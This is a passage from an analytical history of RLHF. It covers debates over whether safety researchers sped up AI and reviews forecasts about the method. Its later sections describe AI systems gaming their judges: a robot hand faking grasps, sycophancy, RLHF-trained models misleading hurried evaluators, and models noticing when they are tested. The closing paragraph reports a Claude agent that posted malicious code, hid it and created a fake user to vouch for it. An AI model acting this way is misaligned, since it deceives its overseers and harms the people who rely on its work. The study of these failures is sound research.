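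Google had therefore built something close to a reward model without help from OpenAI's safety team. It used the scores only to choose among finished replies, which requires extra computing for every answer, whereas RLHF does most of its extra computing once, during training. Google might well have added reinforcement learning if it had been selling a chatbot to millions of people, but it did not open LaMDA to the general public before ChatGPT appeared.

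That delay seems to have had little to do with training methods. The journalist Karen Hao reports that after GPT-3, Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, urged colleagues to pool their computing power and train one giant model, and that Google's leaders agreed only after ChatGPT had frightened them. A company that sees no market for chatbots may not adopt RLHF even if the method is easy to discover.

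Meta released Llama 2 less than eight months after ChatGPT, which suggests how quickly a company could move once it saw that there was a market. But Meta could follow published methods, and a company without them would presumably have taken longer.

### The argument between Christiano and Habryka

In January 2023, Christiano replied to safety researchers who blamed RLHF for speeding up AI. He argued that the method was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitating good examples worked nearly as well and developers could fix many obvious faults in cruder ways. He wrote that RLHF would become more important over time, but that by then more people would have had a reason to develop it.

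Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities research as much as $10 billion of investment would have, because it set Google and Microsoft racing each other, and he attributed most of its success to RLHF. He also argued that in the year and a half since GPT-3, no other company had set up its own RLHF training except Anthropic, which had many of the same people. The gap was actually nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his argument. He overlooked DeepMind, but this hardly weakens his argument, since Irving worked there.

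His claim about the only difference was wrong, because ChatGPT started from a better model than GPT-3 and OpenAI had also given it supervised training on conversations. Christiano added that ordinary users could talk to it directly, that it was much easier to try than a service for software developers, and that it surprised a public that had not noticed how far language models had come. He thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had used only supervised learning on good dialogues, and that people would eventually have discovered what these models could do, probably by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

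As evidence, Christiano pointed to two models that OpenAI had sold to developers. The earlier one, text-davinci-002, had only supervised fine-tuning, while text-davinci-003 had full RLHF. He had seen direct comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. One participant in the discussion noted that OpenAI might also have used newer data for the later model, so the difference may not all be due to RLHF. Another had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT much better from the first day, and doubted that a convenient web page could explain the excitement. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 only a few days before ChatGPT, so the public had little chance to react to RLHF without the chat window.

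However, OpenAI trained even text-davinci-002 partly on answers that people had scored, so the model's success does not show how the company would have managed without any work on human feedback.

Habryka replied that RLHF can train a model for a much wider range of goals. He thought that writing enough good dialogues would have taken far more work and given developers less control over the embarrassing statements that had ruined earlier chatbots. Christiano answered that written examples give developers finer control over what a model says, and that OpenAI had surely used them for ChatGPT too. He said earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were much weaker.

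OpenAI's tests of InstructGPT partly support each side. Contractors clearly preferred it to its supervised counterpart, but they were mostly judging helpfulness on ordinary requests, whereas Habryka was concerned with a chatbot's worst behaviour. Another participant suggested that RLHF might make only a modest difference to good answers and a larger one to bad answers, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely by its bad answers.

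### What Sydney showed

In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened and insulted some of its users. People outside the company guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took it as an example of what the next best technique would produce. He judged the result "economically unviable" and predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it.

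The guesses might have been wrong, and even if they were right, Microsoft might have done its supervised training badly. One participant pointed out that Sydney often repeated itself, while LaMDA and text-davinci-002 did not, even though neither had gone through RLHF. Habryka accepted that poor data was a plausible explanation, but he offered to bet that if Microsoft only did more supervised training, its chatbot would still fail much more badly than ChatGPT.

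Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI whose guesses Habryka had relied on, added that a model's average score on tame tests may be a poor guide to how it behaves when people try to provoke it. This counts against Christiano's comparison of the two OpenAI models. But Branwen also noted that Sydney could search the web, where users were planting text for it to find. ChatGPT did not face that kind of attack, which makes the two products harder to compare. Sydney shows that a company could release a powerful model with inadequate training, but not how well careful supervised training would have worked.

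### Would John Schulman have done it anyway?

John Schulman, whose team Christiano believed had built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded. Christiano's most specific argument was that Schulman would have made that move even without any earlier work on RLHF, and would then have done "this or something else equally good".

Habryka was unimpressed, because Schulman also cared about safety. He suggested that Schulman might not have pursued RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to commercial AI. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Habryka said RLHF teams at other organisations would be more convincing evidence, provided they had no connection to Christiano.

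Schulman had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and worked at the same company as the safety team. His judgment is therefore reasonable evidence of what OpenAI would have done without Christiano, but poor evidence of what the industry would have done without safety researchers.

### Ten billion dollars, converted into weeks

The argument over $10 billion was partly a misunderstanding. Christiano at first compared the figure with OpenAI's valuation, while Habryka meant investment in AI everywhere, including large technology companies' internal spending. Habryka guessed that this came to between $200 billion and $500 billion in 2023, which made $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably agree with that. Another participant thought that estimate was much too high and suggested about $50 billion for the major companies together. ChatGPT would then have to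 account for a fifth of the spending, which is harder to believe.

Christiano had also objected that one could claim effects this large for GPT-3, the transformer and Microsoft's decision to back OpenAI, and that such effects would soon add up to more than all the variation in AI investment. He later realized that the variation could accommodate more of them, because independent influences partly cancel and only their squares add up. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent influences could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² equals 100².

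Christiano and Habryka agreed about the money but disagreed about how much sooner ChatGPT would bring powerful AI. Christiano guessed that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka's guess was closer to eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought this money went more directly towards artificial general intelligence than most AI investment did, and that there was some chance a race between Microsoft and Google would change a great deal. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, so by his figures RLHF alone brought powerful AI at least four to eight weeks closer. After the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January, he raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half.

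In a note he added much later, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He called them wild guesses, and thought he was probably among the hundred people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten.

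Christiano points out that safety researchers were a tiny part of the field and were not trying to speed it up. His argument holds if progress depends on total effort. But a small team can have a large effect if it removes an obstacle holding everyone else back, and Habryka believed that RLHF had done so. Christiano's low estimate therefore depends on his claim that supervised training would have been nearly as good, while Habryka's higher one depends on that claim being wrong and on nobody else removing the obstacle for some time.

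Another participant objected that Christiano's work either made no difference, because others would have developed RLHF anyway, or did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner matters a lot", and that speeding things up is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. Earlier development lets safety researchers move on to harder problems sooner, just as it lets companies sell products sooner. He conceded, however, that the more ambitious safety methods he had hoped to build on RLHF did not work well with models of GPT-3's size. Safety researchers would therefore have lost less than he had expected by waiting for others to develop RLHF, and he found this the most compelling argument against the value of his work.

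### Ellen's charge of acceleration

In 2025 Remmelt Ellen, who had supported research teams at a training programme called AI Safety Camp, accused Dario Amodei and his colleagues of acting as "moderate accelerationists" who sped up AI while giving flawed safety reasons for doing so. He focused on eight people who had worked together at OpenAI and later founded, led or advised Anthropic. His case included RLHF, which he thought had made GPT models safe on the surface and therefore possible to sell. He told readers that his account was deliberately one-sided.

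Ellen used Hao's reporting to argue that none of this was inevitable. A Chinese AI researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for such a project without a clear idea of what it would produce. In 2019, OpenAI researchers showed Bill Gates an enlarged GPT-2, which swayed him just enough for Microsoft to invest $1 billion in the company. Ellen suggested that if safety researchers had not helped build GPT-2, OpenAI might not have had the computing power for GPT-3. He guessed that a product like ChatGPT arrived at least a few years earlier because OpenAI existed.

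Nearly all of this evidence concerns the scaling of language models. Ellen came close to arguing the opposite about RLHF. He thought that any company first to market would probably have fine-tuned its models for many of the same safety qualities, because customers and regulators would have demanded it, and he cited Microsoft's repairs to Sydney. If so, these researchers' work on human feedback was more replaceable than their work on scaling. Christiano also thought that safety researchers could be criticized more strongly for training language models than for RLHF, though they shared responsibility for that training with colleagues who wanted larger models for other reasons.

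An Anthropic employee who had joined in 2021 strongly disagreed with Ellen. The employee thought that many of his facts were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on the company, and said they would have resigned long ago if the charge were true. But the employee gave few details and did not address how much the earlier work at OpenAI had sped things up. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, answered the complaint that safety-minded donors had made the company possible. He was sure its founders could have raised as much from ordinary investors, perhaps on better terms.

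One respondent, who did not claim to speak for Anthropic, conceded that the release of GPT-3 had clearly accelerated AI without any direct benefit to safety, but thought Ellen was focusing on the wrong harm. The respondent argued that if people who worry about AI avoid the leading companies, the main result is that those companies employ people who worry less, and any delay is small by comparison. The respondent also argued that if language models had arrived later, developers would already have had faster chips and could have improved the models more abruptly, leaving less time to study each generation. Christiano had made the same argument for RLHF. Ellen objected that the boom in language models had led Nvidia and its suppliers to develop and make more chips. The respondent agreed, but still expected an earlier start to mean slower progress later. Ellen admitted that he did not know how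 to model the question soundly.

### Days, weeks and years

These estimates seem to contradict one another partly because each imagines the removal of something different:

| Whose guess | What is removed | What is delayed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI, 2017 to 2020 | Powerful AI | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | Powerful AI | One to four weeks |
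| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | Powerful AI | Eight to sixteen weeks |
| Ellen | OpenAI | A product like ChatGPT | At least a few years |

Delaying a product by years could delay powerful AI by much less, because companies that started late could catch up by spending more. Ellen and Christiano could therefore both be roughly right. None of the four guesses is an estimate of the delay to RLHF alone.

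RLHF would probably have been adopted without safety researchers. Academics had already trained text systems on human judgments, Google was collecting such judgments for LaMDA, and Meta adopted the full method within months of seeing it succeed. But safety researchers probably sped up its adoption, because the people who first made the method work on large language models nearly all came from the safety teams or worked alongside them. They may have sped it up by a year or two, though that is a guess from a handful of cases. How much this head start affected chatbots depends on how well companies could have managed with supervised training in the meantime, a question Christiano and Habryka never settled.

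## Which predictions about the method came true

People who worked on RLHF, or argued about it, made forecasts that later events have tested. They published some at the time, but others are known only from what people remembered in January 2023, when Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka were arguing about the method's effects. Among the sceptics, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argued in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) that much more capable systems, trained in ways similar to today's, could learn to act deceptively to get higher reward. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (August 2022) that RLHF would hide problems.

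| Claim | Who | Date | Source | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine trained for approval will do what looks good to its overseer | Christiano | December 2014 | Published then | Came true |
| Deep learning reaching human-level performance is "highly improbable" | Christiano | About 2015 | Published then | Wrong for many tasks |
| A system may exploit its judge's biases and blind spots | Christiano | May 2016 | Published then | Came true |
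| A learned reward may give absurdly high scores to odd behaviour | Amodei and colleagues | June 2016 | Published then | Came true |
| Occasional rewards can train a system to play Atari games | Amodei and colleagues | June 2016 | Published then | Came true in 2017 |
| The 2017 paper will get a lot of attention | Anonymous referee | 2017 | Published then | Came true |
| Language models are the most important setting | Christiano, Geoffrey Irving | 2017 | Recalled in 2023 | Came true |
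| A version for language models will be complete by mid-2018 | Christiano | 2017 | Recalled in 2023 | More than a year late |
| Debate and task decomposition will work on a small GPT-3 model | Christiano | By 2020 | Recalled in 2023 | Wrong by a factor of about 100 |
| RLHF is unlikely to have a very large commercial effect | Christiano, according to Habryka | 2021 or 2022 | Recalled in 2023 by a critic | Wrong, if he said it |
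| RLHF will hide problems until it is too late | Wentworth | August 2022 | Published then | Partly true; the worst part is untested |
| More capable systems could deceive people for reward | Ngo and colleagues | 2022 | Published then | Early cases only |

Christiano volunteered that he had been wrong about his schedule and about model size, which makes these admissions easy to believe. Researchers seldom publish their schedules, so documents from the time probably make them look like better forecasters than they were.

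### Pleasing the judge

Christiano gave the warning in several forms in his early posts. The most practical is in *Human arguments and AI control*, an undated post on his blog. He imagined AI systems that explain their proposed actions to a person, and assumed that training would make the explanations as compelling as possible, whether or not they were honest. He asked whether the person could still tell good actions from bad ones.

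Christiano thought researchers could find out by using people in place of the machines. Experts who don't care about the truth would advise a judge who has little time and knows little about their field. The judge's only power would be to decide what the experts are rewarded for. For example, the judge could ask one expert for a recommendation, have another argue against it, and reward whoever was more persuasive. He worried that the experiment would be too easy, because human experts might be polite or bad at deception.

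In June 2017, Amodei and colleagues reported a real case in OpenAI's announcement. A robot they were training to grasp objects learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The judges saw a flat picture and could not tell how far away the hand was. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. They warned that the method was only as good as people's intuition about what looks correct.

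The robot did not need to understand that it was fooling anyone. Training reinforced whatever people approved of, and they approved of the behavior that fooled them. Training can therefore push very simple systems, as well as clever ones, toward such behavior. The problem was easy to fix, but only because somebody had already noticed it.

### Measuring over-optimisation

The hand exploited a weakness in its judges, but a policy can also exploit mistakes in the reward model, as policies did in the Atari experiments of 2018 and the summarisation experiments of 2020. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set out to measure how this failure grows.

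The measurements would have needed far more human judgments than the researchers could afford, so they substituted the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these choices. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model. The gold model's score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising.

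One way of optimising is to have the language model write n answers and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. For this method, the real score closely followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have drifted from the original model's usual output (it is the square root of the KL divergence). The number α sets how quickly the answers improve at first, and β sets how soon over-optimisation takes over. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25:

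| Answers to choose from | Drift d | Real score R |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

In this example, choosing from 22,000 answers is no better than choosing from six. Halving β would put the peak twice as far out and make it twice as high. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula after trying values of n up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it with n as high as 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with a slightly different formula.

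Larger reward models allowed higher real scores. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. The KL penalty was disappointing because it had much the same effect as stopping training early, although the researchers thought this might depend on their settings.

The gold model's choices were perfectly consistent, so the experiment shows what happens when a reward model fails to match its judge, but not what happens when the judge is wrong.

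Rafailov and colleagues found the same pattern in direct preference optimisation and related methods, which do not use a separate reward model (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). Correcting for the length of answers did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit rule for the effect of the number of comparisons, which a company would want to know when deciding how many to buy.

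### Flattery

Researchers call it sycophancy when a chatbot pleases its judges by telling users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues looked for its source in the comparisons that Anthropic had collected to make its assistant helpful. They described each pair of answers by 23 features, such as whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model that predicted people's choices from those features.

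The statistical model predicted 71.3% of unseen choices correctly, compared with about 72% for Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter reward model, so its features captured most of what the reward model had learned. Other things being equal, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs. A reward model that predicted these choices perfectly would therefore still reward some flattery.

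In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, a few days after releasing it, because the updated model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback, and that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This is very close to what Christiano warned of in 2014, although the flattery was so obvious that users complained almost at once.

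Two studies from November 2026 suggest that human preferences are only part of the explanation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in several families of models. In every family, the finished model agreed with users' opinions more than the pretrained one did, but training on preferences added little or nothing. Excessive validation of users and reluctance to give direct advice both jumped during supervised fine-tuning. Pretrained models already tended to accept the user's framing of a question, but some of their answers were malformed, so the starting levels are uncertain.

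These results do not entirely rule out human judgment as a cause. Developers sometimes choose supervised fine-tuning examples based on human ratings, as OpenAI did for text-davinci-002, and those examples could introduce the same preferences at that earlier stage.

The other study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), examined three collections of comparisons and took into account whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. It also describes two 2026 studies by Cheng and colleagues. One found slightly more flattery in preferred answers across four datasets, and the other found that people can prefer and trust flattering advice about their relationships. The warning about flattery was right, but the pressure from preferences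 seems weaker and less consistent than a simple version of the warning implies.

### Convincing without being correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested the more serious warning, that a system would get better at persuading its judges without getting better at its task. They trained two models with about 7 billion parameters each, one to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and the other to write computer programs.

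Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer about the passages, and ten university students had ten minutes to judge each program. The students could write and run their own tests. All the judges earned more for being right. The researchers could check the judgments against reliable answers they already had from people who had worked without a time limit.

They rewarded the question-answering model in two ways. One reward model had learned from judgments of this particular task, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. RLHF barely changed how often either model was correct, but it had a large effect on the judges:

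| Task and reward | Increase in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of the same task | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the judges saw wrong answers both times. The trained model invented or cherry-picked evidence from the passages and argued consistently for false conclusions. Its programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for, and some wrong programs passed every test the students wrote.

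These conditions made deception easier. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, perhaps a quarter of an hour's reading, so nobody could read one properly in three minutes. The reward for programs came from tests rather than people. The students' own tests were usually few and simple, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. The models were also small compared with commercial chatbots. Even so, nobody had designed the rewards to encourage deception, and the experiment is the best direct evidence that Christiano's warning was right.

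### Two bets that paid off

*Concrete Problems* predicted in 2016 that learning from occasional rewards would be feasible. The prediction was unusually specific and even included the use of Atari games. Christiano and Amodei both co-wrote the paper and then helped carry out the experiment, so the prediction was partly a plan. But the experiment could easily have failed, as some of their runs on Pong and Qbert did.

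The evidence for the choice of language models relies more on memory. Christiano recalled in 2023 that he and Irving had both considered language the most important setting by 2017. OpenAI's safety team kept working on language after the disappointing prototype of 2017, which supports his account.

The safety researchers were right about the setting, but they had chosen it largely for methods that would go beyond RLHF. The first major success was a chatbot that answered everyday requests. Christiano also does not seem to have foreseen how capable language models would become, though his published doubts about deep learning date from about 2015 and he may have dropped them by 2017. In November 2026 he told Patel that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down.

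### Late, too small and undervalued

After the 2017 experiment, Christiano planned to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018. By the end of that year, he also hoped to have a prototype of amplification, in which a model helps a person with parts of a hard question. He later judged both schedules to be about 2.5 times too optimistic. The dates of the language work roughly match that estimate, since he had allowed a year for it and OpenAI published its first language results in September 2019, 27 months after he made the plan.

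His error about model size was larger. He had expected debate and task splitting to start working "interestingly" with Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models that OpenAI sold, and he concluded that he had been wrong by about two orders of magnitude. OpenAI did not publish Curie's size, but people usually estimate it at about 6.7 billion parameters. A model a hundred times larger would have 670 billion, nearly four times as many as the largest GPT-3. The safety researchers were right about RLHF, which they saw as a first step, but badly wrong about how soon they could move on to debate and task splitting.

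Whether Christiano misjudged RLHF's commercial effect is harder to establish. Habryka said he had been telling people for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI. He recalled that Christiano thought an effect as large as ChatGPT's was quite unlikely, mostly because people who cared more about capabilities would already have been working on the method if it were so valuable. Habryka admitted he might be misremembering.

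Christiano neither confirmed nor denied this account. He said that his team had worked on RLHF "before it was a big deal commercially" and that others would have developed it once it mattered. The argument Habryka attributed to him depends on companies quickly finding and exploiting whatever would be profitable, and Google's slowness to offer LaMDA to the public suggests that they don't always do this.

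In both the 2017 paper and DeepMind's 2018 plan, safety researchers anticipated practical applications of the method, but they did not predict that human feedback would help create one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history.

*InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, an undated post written soon after OpenAI published InstructGPT, predicted that the work would be "a big deal" and would interest people who cared only about capabilities, because a small model had matched one more than a hundred times its size. This prediction was easier to make than earlier ones because the results were already available.

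### Were the failures easy to foresee?

Much of the warning goes back at least to Norbert Wiener in 1960. Goodhart's law, an adage in economics, holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, as can happen when teachers teach to a test or salespeople work for a bonus.

Researchers outside the safety community had also seen machines exploit the rewards they were trained on. Wen and colleagues cite a 2017 summarisation project by Paulus and others, in which a model learned to score well on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, by writing barely readable summaries. In 2012 Knox and Stone, who created TAMER, described a problem closer to the failures of RLHF. Human trainers tend to give more reward than punishment, so a program could go round in circles to collect approval and never finish its task.

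The general warning was therefore a safe prediction, and safety researchers deserve only modest credit for it. Their more distinctive contribution was to ask what happens when the output looks right to the person judging it but is wrong. An unreadable summary does limited harm because people can reject it, whereas they accept a convincing wrong answer. Wen and colleagues point out that misleading people is harder to learn than exploiting an automatic score, since the model must find tricks that work on people who took no part in its training.

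Most earlier academic work on comparisons treated bad judgments as noise to average out with more data or a better statistical model. Christiano's example of a copied picture is a different problem, because asking more judges does not help if none of them has seen the original. He described it in 2016, before the robot hand and before anyone had trained a large language model on human comparisons.

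### Does RLHF hide problems?

Wentworth thought these failures made RLHF "uniquely terrible" among alignment proposals. He compared it to a software company that pays its programmers to reduce error messages on a manager's screen. The programmers fix some errors and stop reporting others, so the screen looks better but customers may be no better off. Engineers normally improve a design by seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Using the robot hand as his example, Wentworth argued that training against human disapproval removes the mistakes people can see and leaves the rest, so a catastrophic error might come without warning.

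One reader replied that RLHF partly fixes problems and partly hides them, so it could make the difference between success and failure if the remaining problems were not too hard. Wentworth answered that companies would train away visible faults anyway because customers complain about them, so he thought safety researchers who worked on RLHF added nothing even where it worked.

Christiano agreed that some behaviour "looks fine" but is bad. In January 2023 he argued that RLHF still made such behaviour easier to study, because researchers could also train models without RLHF, or train one with weak judges and have stronger judges check the results. If nobody used RLHF, he said, developers would try many cruder fixes first, and researchers would have fewer realistic examples of a system misleading its overseers. He also doubted that leaving simple faults unfixed would push companies to find deeper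 solutions.

The experiment by Wen and colleagues followed almost exactly the design he had suggested, with hurried judges whose decisions the researchers checked against better answers. RLHF made errors harder to see, as Wentworth had predicted, and researchers could expose this by checking the judges, as Christiano had said they could. A further test favours Wentworth. A technique that examines a model's internal activity had detected deliberately planted misbehaviour almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance on these models.

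It is much harder to test whether RLHF hides anything catastrophic. People discovered the copied summaries, the flattering GPT-4o and the robot hand, but there may be other failures that nobody has found. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. Christiano similarly predicted in 2023 that some systems trained to earn high reward would behave well until they could overpower their overseers, and then abruptly stop.

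By November 2026 he was describing early signs of this kind of behaviour. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI systems "can become aware that they are being tested", and reports his view that they already adjust to what they think an evaluator wants. If so, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, which is the problem Wentworth had in mind.

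Field reports that Christiano, at the same lectures, described a safety evaluation of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete its assigned challenge. When the software's maintainers obstructed it, the agent hid what it had done and created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request. Field presents this as an example of models learning to game their grading. The agent misled people who could stop it in an attempt to win their approval, though the deception was discovered. The case does not show that RLHF was responsible, because developers now also train such agents in several other ways.
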